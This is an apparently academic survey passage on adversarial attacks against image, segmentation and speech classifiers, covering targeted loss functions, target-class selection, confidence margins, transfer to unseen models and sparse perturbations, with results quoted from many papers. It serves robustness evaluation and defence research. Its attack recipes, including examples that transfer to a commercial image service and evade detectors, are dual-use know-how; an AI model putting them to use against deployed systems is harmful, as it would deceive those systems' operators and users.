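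Croce and Hein changed the denominator of the DLR to stop the loss from being constant. If the denominator were still z₍₁₎ − z₍₃₎ and the target had the third-largest logit, then on a correctly classified input z₍₁₎ would be z_y and z₍₃₎ would be z_t. The loss would always be (z_y − z_t)/(z_y − z_t) = 1, and its gradient would be zero. Using z₍₄₎ alone would cause the same problem for a target with the fourth-largest logit. Averaging z₍₃₎ and z₍₄₎ avoids both cases unless the two are tied. Because the average includes z₍₄₎, the loss needs at least four classes, so on a three-class network the attacker has to use one of the other two losses.

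The table uses the earlier example, with logits (5, 3, 1, 0) and class 1 correct.

| Loss | Target: class 2 | Target: class 3 | Target: class 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted cross-entropy | 2.149 | 4.149 | 5.149 |
| Targeted margin | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| DLR with the old denominator | 0.5 | 1 (constant) | 1.25 |
| Targeted DLR | 0.444 | 0.889 | 1.111 |

The numerator of the targeted DLR ignores every class except y and t, so a negative value means that the input is misclassified, but not necessarily as t. If the logits move to (2, 4, 3, 0) and the target is class 3, the targeted DLR is −0.33 even though the model predicts class 2. The targeted margin is 1, which correctly indicates that the attack has not yet succeeded.

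When the target ranks low, the new denominator can also make a descent step raise the correct class's logit. With class 4 as the target, the gradient's weights on the four logits (5, 3, 1, 0) are −0.025, 0, 0.123 and −0.099. A descent step mostly raises class 4 relative to class 3, but it also raises the correct class a little. The correct class's logit keeps rising until the target's logit exceeds the average of the third and fourth largest. The loss therefore suits targets that already rank near the top.

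### Ways to pick the target

Carlini and Wagner use the first three rules in the table below. The last two take less computation because they need only one attack per image. K is the number of classes.

| Rule | How the attacker picks t | Attacks per image | What the result measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random | any wrong class, with equal chances | 1 | the typical cost of a specified error |
| Easiest | attack every wrong class, keep the cheapest | K − 1 | the cost of any error at all |
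| Hardest | attack every wrong class, keep the most expensive | K − 1 | the cost of being able to force any answer |
| Least likely | the class with the lowest probability on the original | 1 | an estimate of the hardest case |
| Runner-up | the wrong class with the largest logit | 1 | an estimate of the easiest case |

The least-likely rule comes from *Adversarial examples in the physical world* (2016). ImageNet has many similar classes, so an untargeted attack may only change the prediction from one breed of sled dog to another. The least likely class usually looks nothing like the true one, so aiming for it produces more serious mistakes, such as classifying a dog as an aeroplane.

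Papers don't use the names of these rules consistently. *A Versatile Framework for Designing Group-Sparse Adversarial Attacks* (Heshmati, Soleimani Roudi et al., 2025) reports a "worst case" for the class in which the model has the least confidence, while Carlini and Wagner use the term for the class that proved most difficult after they had attacked all of them. The least likely class isn't always the most difficult, so the first paper's worst-case figure can be lower than Carlini and Wagner's would be.

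An attacker can fix the runner-up class at the start or choose it again at every step. Heshmati and colleagues do the latter to turn their targeted attack into an untargeted one. Fixing the class at the start gives a true targeted attack, which is usually easy.

Some classes are hard targets for most images. *One Surrogate to Fool Them All* (2025) attacked classifiers without access to their gradients, using perturbations built on a different model. The attack worked for most target classes but had relatively low success with "road" in CIFAR-100 and "labrador" in ImageNet. The paper attributes this to the classifier recognising some classes by colour or other coarse features that a small perturbation can't easily imitate. An evaluation that uses one fixed target for all images could therefore overstate or understate the attack's success, and results for each target class are more informative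 than one average.

### What the choice costs

Carlini and Wagner attacked 1,000 images from each of three datasets and succeeded every time. For the pixel counts, their algorithm starts with all pixels and eliminates those that matter least. The table gives the mean perturbation size.

| Data and measure | Easiest target | Random target | Hardest target |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, pixels | 8.5 | 16 | 33 |
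| CIFAR-10, pixels | 5.9 | 13 | 24 |
| ImageNet, pixels | 48 | 410 | 5,200 |
| MNIST, ℓ2 | 1.36 | 1.76 | 2.60 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ2 | 0.17 | 0.33 | 0.51 |
| ImageNet, ℓ2 | 0.32 | 0.96 | 2.22 |
| MNIST, ℓ∞ | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.23 |
| CIFAR-10, ℓ∞ | 0.0092 | 0.013 | 0.019 |
| ImageNet, ℓ∞ | 0.004 | 0.006 | 0.01 |

For ImageNet, the paper's column headings are "untargeted" and "least likely" instead of easiest and hardest, but the text describes approximating the easiest and hardest cases from 100 random target classes per image. If the text is right, the sample included the easiest class only about 10% of the time, and the extremes over all 999 wrong classes would be further apart than 48 and 5,200. If the headings are right, 5,200 is the figure for the least likely class, which may not be the hardest.

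On either reading, the choice of target affects the number of pixels far more than it affects the other measures. From the first column to the last, the ImageNet pixel count grows by a factor of 108, the ℓ2 size by a factor of 7 and the ℓ∞ size by a factor of 2.5. One likely reason is that a sparse attack uses the most influential pixels first, so each additional pixel has less effect. The elimination algorithm may also leave more unnecessary pixels in a large set than in a small one, since it doesn't guarantee the minimum.

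The 5,200 pixels are 5.8% of a 299 × 299 image, and the 48 pixels are 0.05%. A model that resists changes to 100 pixels could therefore be safe from most attackers who need a particular wrong class but still be fooled by almost any attacker who will accept any wrong class.

The choice of target also matters more when there are more classes. Reaching a random target class requires changing about twice as many pixels as reaching the easiest one on MNIST and CIFAR-10, but more than eight times as many on ImageNet. A random choice picks the easiest wrong class one time in nine when there are ten classes, but almost never when there are 1,000.

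Targeted attacks also tend to require larger changes to the image because other classes may lie between the original class and the region of inputs that the model assigns to the target. *Rectifying Adversarial Examples Using Their Vulnerabilities* (2026), which tries to recover the original label of an attacked image, notes that targeted examples usually lie farther from the original. The paper's attacks targeted the classes that the model ranked second to fifth, and the paper predicted that recovery would become harder with each rank.

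Images that the classifier already gets wrong count as zeros, which lowers the averages for the easiest target. Carlini and Wagner avoided this on ImageNet by using only images that the network classified correctly.

### Several targeted runs as one untargeted attack

An attacker who will accept any wrong class often gets a stronger attack by targeting each one in turn and keeping the best result than by running a single untargeted attack. Carlini and Wagner describe the untargeted attack as a more efficient but often less accurate shortcut.

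The weakness of the shortcut lies in the untargeted margin, z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i, because its "largest other logit" can belong to different classes at different points of the search. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, explain the problem with an input that is a single number. To put figures on their example, let the attacker shift the input by δ, anywhere from −1 to 1, and let class 1 be correct, with

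z_1 − z_2 = 1 − 0.8δ and z_1 − z_3 = 1 + 1.5δ

Class 2 can never win, since it is still 0.2 behind at δ = 1. Class 3 wins once δ is below −0.67. The untargeted margin is the smaller of the two gaps. If the search starts at a positive δ, class 2 has the smaller gap, so the search moves right and stops at δ = 1, where the classification is still correct. A random start therefore fails half the time, and two random starts both fail a quarter of the time. A run that targets class 3 minimises only 1 + 1.5δ and reaches δ = −1 from any starting point.

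In a neural network, the highest-scoring wrong class can also change during the search. The gradient then points towards the new class, and progress towards the old one may be lost. Gowal and colleagues avoid this by minimising z_y − z_t with t fixed in each run. This loss is weaker than the targeted margin because a third class may score highest, but it is enough for an untargeted attack, since the answer is wrong whenever z_t exceeds z_y.

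Targeting each of the K − 1 wrong classes in turn provably finds the best possible attack on a linear model if the set of allowed inputs is convex, as it is under the usual ℓ∞ limit. Each gap z_y − z_t is linear in the input, so gradient descent reaches its minimum from any start, and the lowest of these minima gives the best attack. The untargeted margin is the minimum of several linear functions, so the search can get stuck in a corner of the allowed set where the model still classifies the input correctly. A limit on the number of changed pixels does not give a convex set, so the proof doesn't cover sparse attacks.

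They also generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes and attacked them using the untargeted margin and two random starts. The attack always succeeded when both wrong classes were within reach, and succeeded 92.39% of the time when only one was. This matters most for well-defended models, which leave few wrong classes within reach.

On real networks there is no such guarantee, but the method helped wherever the network behaved almost linearly near the image. With the same number of gradient steps, it lowered the robust accuracy of a widely studied CIFAR-10 model from 44.51% to 44.05%, and that of the TRADES model from 53.70% to 53.07%. On an MNIST model that behaved much less linearly, it did slightly worse than ordinary PGD, leaving robust accuracy at 88.43% compared with 88.21%. For that model, it was better to spend the computation on more random starts with a single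 loss.

The method can also change how two defences compare. Under ordinary PGD, an ImageNet network with added "denoising" layers appeared more robust than one without them, but under the multi-target attack the two were about equal. The developers had trained both networks against random targets. Gowal and colleagues suggest that the denoising network had fewer wrong classes that an attack could reach, and that an ordinary untargeted search is most likely to miss such classes when there are few of them.

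### Nine targets out of a thousand

AutoAttack uses the multi-target approach in two of its four attacks: Auto-PGD with the targeted DLR loss, and FAB, which looks for the smallest successful perturbation. Both aim in turn at the nine wrong classes with the largest logits on the original image.

Croce and Hein compared these with the untargeted versions. Outside MNIST, the targeted Auto-PGD was stronger on 35 of 36 models and the targeted FAB on 29 of 32. The largest gain was on a CIFAR-10 defence whose robust accuracy fell from 48.41% to 35.93%. Extra computation may explain part of the gain, since the targeted attacks had nine targets and the untargeted ones had five random starts. On MNIST, the targeted Auto-PGD was weaker on six of nine models, by up to 1.4 points, which agrees with the result of Gowal and colleagues.

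Multi-target runs also find errors that a strong single loss misses. Xie and colleagues combined their probability-margin attack with one other attack at a time on ten CIFAR-10 models. Adding the nine-target Auto-PGD lowered robust accuracy the most on every model, by up to 0.52 points. Across all 29 of their models, the two attacks together reduced robust accuracy slightly further than the full AutoAttack did, in a quarter of the time.

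Nine targets cover every wrong class in CIFAR-10 but fewer than 1% of those in ImageNet. *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks* (Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir, 2024) shows ImageNet images on which AutoAttack fails but an attack aimed at a lower-ranked class succeeds. The successful target had the 18th-largest logit in one case and the 52nd-largest in another.

The largest logits are not always the best targets because they show only how far behind a class is, not how quickly it can catch up. In a linear model, the smallest ℓ2 perturbation that brings class t level with class y has size

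(z_y − z_t) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_t‖₂

If a wrong class's logit is 2 below the correct class's and the gap closes at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, the attacker must move the image a distance of 2. A class that is 5 below but gains at a rate of 5 is a distance of 1 away. MALT divides the gap by the rate once, at the original image, for each of the 100 wrong classes with the largest logits. It then runs Auto-PGD with each of the nine classes with the smallest ratios as the target.

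On five ImageNet models, MALT reduced robust accuracy by only 0.02 to 0.06 percentage points more than AutoAttack did, which is at most three images in a test set of 5,000. It broke every image that AutoAttack broke and ran about five times faster. Melamed and colleagues also tried ranking all the classes instead of the top 100 on one model, and the accuracy was the same. Attacking only nine classes therefore seems to have little effect on untargeted evaluations of these models. But MALT has the same limit of nine, so these results don't measure how many vulnerable classes both methods miss.

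The ranking formula has to match the way the attacker measures the perturbation. Under an ℓ∞ limit, the attacker divides the logit gap by the ℓ1 norm of the gradient difference. If the attacker may change only k colour values, the linear estimate of how much the gap can shrink is the sum of the k largest reductions possible from changing single values within the valid range. A class that depends on a few very influential pixels may then be a much better target than one would expect from its logit.

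### Sets of acceptable classes

Many attackers want something between any error and one particular error. Let S be the set of wrong classes they would accept. The targeted margin then becomes

L_S = max_{i∉S} z_i − max_{t∈S} z_t

which is negative exactly when a class in S wins. If S contains only t, this is the targeted margin, and if S contains every class except y, it is the untargeted one. To exclude uninteresting confusions between dog breeds, the evaluator can let S be all the classes that are not dogs.

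Maximising the total probability of S doesn't guarantee that the model predicts a class in S. If three acceptable classes have a probability of 0.2 each, their total is 0.6, but the model still predicts another class with a probability of 0.4. The margin L_S avoids this problem, although its second maximum can switch between members of S during the search. Separate runs for the most promising members also help with this switching.

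A stricter attacker may want all the classes in a set T to rank above all the others. The loss for this goal uses a minimum in place of the second maximum:

L_T = max_{i∉T} z_i − min_{t∈T} z_t

*GSBA$^K$* (2025) pursues this goal with access only to the model's scores. In one example, the attack made four unrelated classes, including "loggerhead" and "hippopotamus", the top four answers for a photograph of a Staffordshire bullterrier. The paper also attacks photographs with two correct labels and distinguishes best, random and worst pairs of target labels. Trying every set quickly becomes impractical as the sets grow, because an ImageNet photograph has about 8 trillion possible sets of five wrong classes.

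### Outputs with many labels

A segmentation network labels every pixel of an image, so it produces a separate list of logits for each position s. If the attacker wants label t_s at position s, the natural loss is a sum of targeted margins:

L = Σ_s max( max_{i≠t_s} z_{s,i} − z_{s,t_s}, −κ )

Once the target leads by κ at a position, the outer maximum prevents a larger lead from reducing the loss. Without it, large margins at easy positions could offset failures at difficult ones. For example, if the inner differences at two positions are −10 and 3, their sum is −7, which suggests success even though the second position does not have its target label. With the outer maximum and κ = 0, the terms are 0 and 3, and their sum stays above zero until each target's score at least ties the highest other score at its position.

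The sum treats all positions equally. An attacker who only wants to remove a pedestrian from the map can restrict the sum to the pedestrian's pixels. If the rest of the map must stay the same, the attacker can also include the surrounding pixels, with their original labels as targets. Dividing the sum by the number of positions also helps, because otherwise the attack loss on a map of 250,000 pixels could outweigh the perturbation-size term unless the penalty weight c were much smaller.

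Attacks on speech recognisers need an extra step because the target text and the recording differ in length. Many recognisers score every character, plus a blank symbol, in each short slice of sound. They then merge repeated characters and delete the blanks, so that "nnoo" and "n-oo" (where "-" is the blank) both become "no". The attacker can choose one sequence that produces the target text and add up the margins over the slices, but a poor choice may make the perturbation larger than necessary. The attacker can instead maximise the total probability of all sequences that produce the target text. This avoids the choice, but the loss no longer directly shows whether the attack has succeeded.

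Other recognisers produce the text one symbol at a time, with each symbol depending on those before it. The attacker can then calculate the margin at each position as if the recogniser had already produced the earlier part of the target text. If every margin favours the target and the recogniser always picks the highest-scoring symbol, it produces the whole target text. An early failure can change everything after it, so the share of positions with a favourable margin is a poor measure of success.

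## Requiring a level of confidence

A targeted attack that stops as soon as t has the highest logit leaves the classifier almost undecided between t and another class. To make the classifier more confident in t, the attacker can require a minimum margin κ or a minimum probability P for t.

### The clipped margin

Carlini and Wagner build the requirement into their loss:

L_κ = max( max_{i≠t} z_i − z_t, −κ )

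The inner part is the targeted margin loss. Suppose κ = 3, the target is class 3 and the attack moves the logits from (5, 3, 1, 0) to (3, 2, 5, 0). The classifier now returns the target with a lead of 2, but the loss is −2 and can still fall to −3. At (2, 1, 6, 0) the lead is 4, and the outer maximum keeps the loss at −3. Once the lead exceeds 3, the loss is constant and its gradient is zero.

A minimum-norm attack adds a penalty on the size of δ. Once the lead exceeds κ, only that penalty has a gradient, and it moves the image back towards the original until the lead falls to κ. The best perturbation therefore has a lead of exactly κ, provided the penalty weight c is large enough for the attack to reach κ. With κ = 0, Carlini and Wagner's default, the target ties with another class and the image lies on the decision boundary. A small positive κ helps the misclassification survive rounding.

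A fixed-budget attack has no size penalty, so clipping only stops the loss from improving once the lead reaches κ. An unclipped loss is therefore better for an evaluator who wants the most confident error within the budget.

The untargeted version, max(z_y − max_{i≠y} z_i, −κ), measures only how far the highest wrong class leads the correct class. Suppose a ten-class network gives the correct class a probability of 0.02 and each of the other nine about 0.109. Every wrong class leads the correct one by 1.69 in logits, yet the network isn't confident in any of them. To require confidence in an untargeted attack, the evaluator has to make one wrong class lead all the other classes, for example by running the targeted version for each wrong class and keeping the smallest successful perturbation.

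### From κ to a probability

Dividing the top and bottom of the softmax by exp(z_t) gives

p_t = 1 / (1 + Σ_{i≠t} exp(z_i − z_t))

If the target leads by at least κ, each of the K − 1 terms in the sum is at most e^(−κ), so

p_t ≥ 1 / (1 + (K − 1) e^(−κ))

The two sides are equal when the lead is exactly κ and all the other classes tie. If the lead is the same but one other class has nearly all the remaining probability, p_t approaches 1/(1 + e^(−κ)). With ten classes and a lead of 0, p_t can therefore be anywhere from 10% to 50%.

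Solving the inequality for κ gives the lead that guarantees a probability P:

κ = ln(P/(1 − P)) + ln(K − 1)

| Required probability | ln(P/(1 − P)) | κ, 10 classes | κ, 100 classes | κ, 1,000 classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 2.20 | 4.60 | 6.91 |
| 90% | 2.20 | 4.39 | 6.79 | 9.10 |
| 99% | 4.60 | 6.79 | 9.19 | 11.50 |
| 99.9% | 6.91 | 9.10 | 11.50 | 13.81 |

Formulas for two classes can mislead when there are more classes. *Logit Margin Matters* (Weng, Luo et al., 2023) uses the two-class formula to show that p_t is close to 1 once the margin passes 6. A margin of 6 gives a p_t of 99.8% with two classes, but it guarantees only 97.8% with ten and 29% with a thousand.

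### Requiring the probability exactly

The κ that guarantees a given confidence is usually stricter than necessary, because the other classes rarely tie. On a 1,000-class network, a lead of 9.10 guarantees the target class 90% confidence, but if one other class holds nearly all the remaining probability, the same lead gives the target 99.99%. The attacker has then made the perturbation larger than 90% confidence requires.

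An exact requirement uses the odds. Let S be the sum of exp(z_i) over all classes except t. Then p_t = exp(z_t)/(exp(z_t) + S) and 1 − p_t = S/(exp(z_t) + S). Dividing the first by the second and taking logarithms gives

ln( p_t / (1 − p_t) ) = z_t − log Σ_{i≠t} exp(z_i)

The left side rises steadily with p_t, so p_t is at least P exactly when

z_t − log Σ_{i≠t} exp(z_i) ≥ ln(P/(1 − P))

For 90%, the right side is ln 9 = 2.20, whatever the number of classes. The matching loss is

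L_P = max( log Σ_{i≠t} exp(z_i) − z_t, −ln(P/(1 − P)) )

Suppose an attack on a four-class network has reached the logits (1, 2, 5, 0), with class 3 as the target. The margin is 3, which is less than the 3.30 that would guarantee a probability of 90%. But the log-sum-exp of the other logits is 2.41, so the log-odds are 2.59 and the target's probability is already 93%. An attack using L_P could stop here, while one using κ = 3.30 would continue.

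Before clipping, the gradient of L_P is

−∇z_t + Σ_{i≠t} q_i ∇z_i, where q_i = exp(z_i)/S

The q_i are the probabilities of the other classes, rescaled to add up to 1. Multiplying this gradient by 1 − p_t gives the gradient of the targeted cross-entropy. L_P therefore moves the input in the same direction as cross-entropy, but its gradient isn't scaled down as the target's probability approaches 1. The implementation has to compute the log-sum-exp from the logits, since computing p_t with the softmax first would bring back the rounding problem.

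### The same κ on different models

Because margins grow with the scale of the logits, κ = 5 may be a much weaker requirement on one network than on another. Defensive distillation is an extreme case. A margin of 20 is more than three times the average sum of the absolute logits on Carlini and Wagner's ordinary network, but only about 4% of that sum on their distilled network.

Stating the requirement as a probability doesn't solve this problem. If the logits grow tenfold, log-odds of 2.20 correspond to a far smaller lead on the original scale, so the attack reaches 90% much closer to the decision boundary. The probabilities may also be poorly calibrated, meaning that predictions made at 90% aren't right nine times out of ten. The softmax doesn't guarantee calibration, because rescaling the logits changes the probabilities but not the predicted class. Even a network that is well calibrated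 on ordinary images can be wrong on every image that an attacker has pushed to 99%.

Within one model, a larger margin often indicates a greater distance from the boundary. Ngnawé, Sahoo and colleagues (2024) compared the two in *Detecting Brittle Decisions for Free*, using CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100 models, most of them trained for ℓ∞ robustness. They estimated each test image's distance with FAB, the minimum-norm attack in AutoAttack, and found correlations with the logit margin of up to 0.86. The correlation was much weaker for two models, both trained with methods designed to increase the distance directly.

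The last layer explains part of the link. It is linear, so the earlier formula for the distance to a tie between two classes applies exactly to its features, with the classes' weight vectors w_i in place of the gradients:

(z_i − z_j) / ‖w_i − w_j‖₂

The logit margin is proportional to the distance, in feature space, to the nearest point where another class ties with the predicted one only if all pairs of class weight vectors are equally far apart. The earlier layers can also stretch or compress distances when they map images to features.

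An evaluator who compares models can set κ for each model from its outputs on clean images, for instance to the median margin of the images it classifies correctly. The attack then has to give the wrong class at least as large a margin as the model typically gives the right one.

### Classifiers that reject uncertain inputs

Some classifiers reject an input unless their largest class probability reaches a threshold τ. An attack on such a classifier must raise the probability of a wrong class to at least τ, so the confidence requirement comes from the classifier.

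Stutz, Hein and Schiele (2019), in *Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training*, trained networks for this purpose. Ordinary adversarial training teaches a network to give the right label with high confidence on attacked images. Their method, CCAT, teaches it to become unsure as the perturbation grows. The training label is a mixture of the correct class, with weight λ, and equal probabilities for all classes, with weight 1 − λ, where

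λ = (1 − min(1, ‖δ‖_∞/ε))^10

The value of λ falls from 0.35 at a tenth of the budget ε to 0.001 at half the budget, where the label is already almost uniform. The hope is that the network will also be unsure about larger perturbations and other kinds of attack.

The usual losses are a poor test of such a network. Take the ten-class output described earlier, with 0.02 for the correct class and 0.109 for each of the others, and compare it with an output that gives the correct class 0.30 and one wrong class 0.70. With τ = 0.6, the classifier rejects the first input and gets the second wrong. But an attacker who minimises the correct class's probability chooses the first, and so does one who minimises the untargeted logit margin, which is −1.69 for the first and −0.85 for the second. Stutz and colleagues instead maximise the largest wrong probability, which in minimised form is

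L_conf = −max_{i≠y} p_i

"Confidence-Calibrated Adversarial Training: Generalizing to Unseen Attacks" (CCAT) sets the confidence threshold τ so that the classifier rejects at most 1% of the clean images it would classify correctly. This rule uses no adversarial examples and adapts to the scale of each model's logits. On SVHN, a dataset of house-number digits, the threshold for CCAT was about 0.6. The paper defines robust error as the number of images for which an attack finds an accepted wrong answer, divided by the number of images that have any accepted version within the perturbation budget.

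The table shows this error as a percentage. Both kinds of network could reject inputs, and both were trained only with ℓ∞ perturbations of up to 0.03.

| Attack limit | SVHN, adversarial training | SVHN, CCAT | CIFAR-10, adversarial training | CIFAR-10, CCAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ℓ∞, 0.03 | 56.0 | 39.1 | 62.7 | 68.4 |
| ℓ∞, 0.06 | 88.4 | 53.1 | 93.7 | 92.4 |
| ℓ2, 2 | 99.4 | 29.0 | 98.4 | 52.2 |
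| ℓ1, 24 | 99.5 | 31.7 | 98.4 | 58.8 |
| ℓ0, 10 | 73.6 | 3.5 | 74.4 | 23.0 |

Stutz and colleagues ran seven attacks with 84 restarts in total and kept the most confident error for each image. Combining the runs made a large difference for CCAT. On SVHN under the first limit, its error was 23.6% with the best single run and 39.1% with all the runs together. On the adversarially trained network, the best single run came close to the combined result, with 52.1% against 56.0%. Stutz and colleagues also found it useful to start some runs from the unchanged image and to accept a step only if it improved the objective.

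The ℓ0 figures warrant more caution than the others. Corner Search, a black-box attack designed for few-pixel changes, was the only black-box method in the set that lowered the correct class's probability instead of raising that of a wrong class. A few-pixel attack aimed at confidence might have produced an error rate above 3.5%.

Stutz and colleagues also tested two detectors that reject inputs using scores other than the softmax confidence. Under the first limit, the two detectors had robust errors of 73.0% and 91.0% on SVHN, and 94.1% and 99.0% on CIFAR-10. The attacks did not use the detectors' scores, so attacks designed to evade the detectors could only raise these errors.

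*USAD*, a newer detector by Zhou, Tian and colleagues (2026), tests whether a batch of inputs differs statistically from clean images. One of its two measures checks whether features are unstable under random noise, assuming that adversarial examples tend to lie near decision boundaries. A high κ moves examples away from the boundary and might weaken this signal. The other measure compares how widely the features spread, which might expose unusually confident examples. The detector found batches of ten adversarial inputs almost every time at an ℓ∞ limit of 4/255, and it withstood an attack designed against it. An evaluator should try several values of κ, since neither the lowest nor the highest is certain to be the hardest to detect.

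### Transfer to a second model

Confidence also matters to an attacker who can't access the model they want to fool. They can attack a source model of their own and hope the adversarial example transfers, meaning the second model makes the same mistake. An example that only just crosses the source model's decision boundary may still be on the correct side of the second model's.

Carlini and Wagner measured how the confidence parameter κ affects transfer between two MNIST networks, each trained on half of the training data. They attacked the first network with κ from 0 to 40 and tested the resulting adversarial examples on the second. The share that transferred rose roughly linearly with κ and levelled off near 100% at about κ = 20. When the second network used defensive distillation, transfer reached 100% only at κ = 40.

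Both values refer to the logits of the undistilled source network, so the distilled network's larger logits don't explain the difference. A probability requirement couldn't have distinguished the two settings, because with ten classes κ = 20 already guarantees that p_t is within 2 × 10⁻⁸ of 1, which rounds to 1 in 32-bit arithmetic. An evaluator testing transfer therefore has to state the requirement in logits.

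The attack had no fixed limit on the size of the perturbation, so raising κ could also have made the change to the image larger. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the effect of confidence from the effect of size. The experiment is still a useful check on a defence because it needs no gradients from the defended model. Carlini and Wagner recommend that anyone proposing a defence build high-confidence examples on an undefended model and show that they fail to transfer.

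### Losses for targeted transfer

Transferring one chosen wrong answer is harder on ImageNet, especially within a fixed budget. Zhao, Liu and Larson (2020), in *On Success and Simplicity*, found that a very simple loss works well:

L_logit = −z_t

This loss raises the target's logit without limit and ignores all other classes. The experiments compared it with targeted cross-entropy and with Po+Trip, an earlier loss designed to stop the gradient from shrinking. All the attacks had an ℓ∞ limit of 16/255 and used momentum, smoothed gradients and random resizing of the image at each step. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 images that a second network assigned to the target class after 300 steps of an attack on a ResNet-50.

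| Loss | DenseNet-121 | VGG-16 | Inception-v3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Targeted cross-entropy | 42.6 | 30.4 | 4.1 |
| Po+Trip | 54.7 | 34.4 | 5.9 |
| Plain logit | 72.5 | 62.7 | 9.4 |

After 20 steps, a common number in earlier work, cross-entropy and the logit loss had similar success rates on DenseNet-121, at 26.9% and 29.3%. The logit loss's advantage also depended on the target. When Zhao and colleagues targeted the second-ranked class, cross-entropy did better, with 89.9% against 83.8%. When they targeted the lowest-ranked class, cross-entropy reached 25.1% and the logit loss 52.8%. On Google's commercial image-recognition service, examples built on four networks together produced the target label for 18 of 100 images with the logit loss and 7 with cross-entropy, although each loss removed the correct label from the service's answers for 51 images.

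Zhao and colleagues attribute the logit loss's advantage to its gradient, which shrinks under cross-entropy as the attack succeeds but not under the logit loss. This can't be the whole explanation, because their published update rule divides each gradient by its ℓ1 norm and then uses only the sign of each entry of the accumulated gradient. The gradient's magnitude therefore hardly matters unless it rounds to zero.

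The directions of the gradients differ too, and this probably matters more. Cross-entropy and the clipped margin also push down the logits of the strongest competing classes. Zhao and colleagues found that the clipped margin transferred much less well than the plain logit loss at every κ they tried. An earlier version of their paper reported an average deficit of 20% with ResNet-50 as the source. Removing the clipping, so that the gradient never stopped, gave results similar to those with a well-chosen κ. They suggest that suppressing other classes interferes with raising the target's logit.

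Weng and colleagues measured the margin, averaged over 50 adversarial examples on a ResNet-50. Under cross-entropy, the margin rose quickly and then levelled off, and later steps lowered the logits of the target and competing classes together. Under the logit loss, it kept growing, even though the competing classes' logits also rose. Examples made with the logit loss transferred much better to VGG-16.

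Their remedy is to divide the logits by a constant T before computing the cross-entropy, which also worked on distilled networks. A margin that previously leveled off at v should now level off at about T × v. With T = 20, the logits behaved much as they did under the plain logit loss. A larger T also makes the weights q_i more even, so each step concentrates less on the strongest rival, which fits the explanation based on direction.

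A second version divides by the current gap between the two largest logits, which avoids choosing T. Once the target has the largest logit, the rescaled gap is always 1, so the rescaled p_t can't exceed 1/(1 + e⁻¹) ≈ 0.73 and the cross-entropy keeps at least 27% of its weight on the target. The best kind of rescaling still depended on the source model. *Improving Transferable Targeted Adversarial Attack via Normalized Logit Calibration* (2024), from the same group, replaces these options with a single normalisation of the logits and reports higher targeted success than the plain logit loss.

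### When more confidence stops helping

An attacker with full access to a classifier that always answers needs only enough confidence for the example to remain adversarial after rounding. If the classifier rejects uncertain inputs, confidence above the rejection threshold τ has no further benefit. Transfer attacks have no such clear threshold, because the attacker controls the margin on the source model but needs a margin on the target model.

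On MNIST, transfer stopped improving at κ ≈ 20 because almost every example already transferred. In Zhao and colleagues' ImageNet tests, raising κ helped at first and then reduced transfer. But a κ too high for the attack to reach leaves the loss unclipped, so this decline is hard to reconcile with their good results without clipping. It is therefore weak evidence that excess confidence reduces transfer, though it suggests that raising κ eventually stops helping.

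A theoretical argument in *Let the Carrier Carry the Attack* (2026) helps to explain why. It considers an ideal classifier and defines γ* as the target's probability minus the largest other probability under that classifier. It then assumes a limit on how far the same margin differs, on average, across the unseen models. If that average difference is at most B and γ* is positive, Markov's inequality implies that the share of unseen models returning the target is at least

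1 − B/γ*

With B = 0.3, a margin of 0.6 guarantees 50% transfer, and the largest possible margin, 1, guarantees 70%. The source model's κ doesn't appear in the formula, so raising it helps only if other models also score the change to the image as more like the target.

Recent comparisons show that an attack's success on the source model is a poor predictor of its success on other models. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Devling into Adversarial Transferability on Image Classification*, tested many untargeted attacks built on a ResNet-50. A basic iterative attack fooled the source model 99.6% of the time but a vision transformer only 7.5% of the time. An attack called GRA fooled the source model slightly less often (97.5%) but the transformer much more often (46.3%).

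Sparse attacks have particular trouble with transfer. GreedyFool adds pixels to the perturbation one after another. With a positive κ, it continues until the margin exceeds κ, so higher confidence requires changing more pixels. In *Transferable Sparse Adversarial Attack*, He, Wang and colleagues (2021) point out that this conflicts with the attack's second stage, which removes unnecessary pixels from the perturbation. In their untargeted test from Inception-v3 to ResNet-50, with no limit on how much each pixel could change, GreedyFool changed 0.67% of the pixels and fooled ResNet-50 15.09% of the time. Their method, which trains a generator network on the whole ImageNet training set and also uses the clipped margin as its attack loss, changed 0.46% of the pixels and succeeded 63.76% of the time. They attribute the gain to learning from many images, which keeps the perturbation from fitting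 one source model too closely.

The choice of source model can matter as much as the loss. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) shows that changing the source model can produce high targeted success under the usual 16/255 limit, and concludes that this setting can overestimate how well an attack transfers. It also tests at 4/255, which it describes as overly strict. Evaluators who report targeted transfer should therefore keep the source model and the limit fixed when comparing values of κ, and repeat the comparison with another source model and a smaller limit.

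## Replacing the pixel count with something that can be minimised

An attack that must change few pixels needs a loss term that falls as the perturbation becomes sparser. A gradient method can't minimise the pixel count directly, because the count has no useful slope. The overview of earlier attacks in *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) includes three replacements: the sum of absolute changes, a smooth version of the count, and a continuous mask that selects the pixels.

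### Why exact minimisation is hard

The pixel count's lack of a useful gradient is only part of the difficulty. Finding the smallest count can be very hard even for a linear classifier, whose gradients are exact.

It is easy to find the fewest pixels an untargeted attack must change to fool a linear classifier. For each wrong class, the attacker works out how much changing each pixel could close the gap to the correct class, then changes the most effective pixels first until the gap closes. The attacker then picks the wrong class that needs the fewest pixels.

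A targeted attack has to make the target class beat every rival class at once. Suppose an image is all black, the target's logit is 0 and every rival's logit is 1. Suppose also that each pixel has an associated set of rivals, and that turning the pixel fully white lowers their logits by 1 and has no other effect. The target's logit is then at least as high as every rival's once each rival is in the set of at least one white pixel. Changing pixels only partially doesn't reduce the number needed, because a rival's logit doesn't fall unless some changed pixel affects it. Finding the fewest pixels therefore means finding the smallest collection of sets that together contain every rival. This is the set-cover problem, which is NP-hard.

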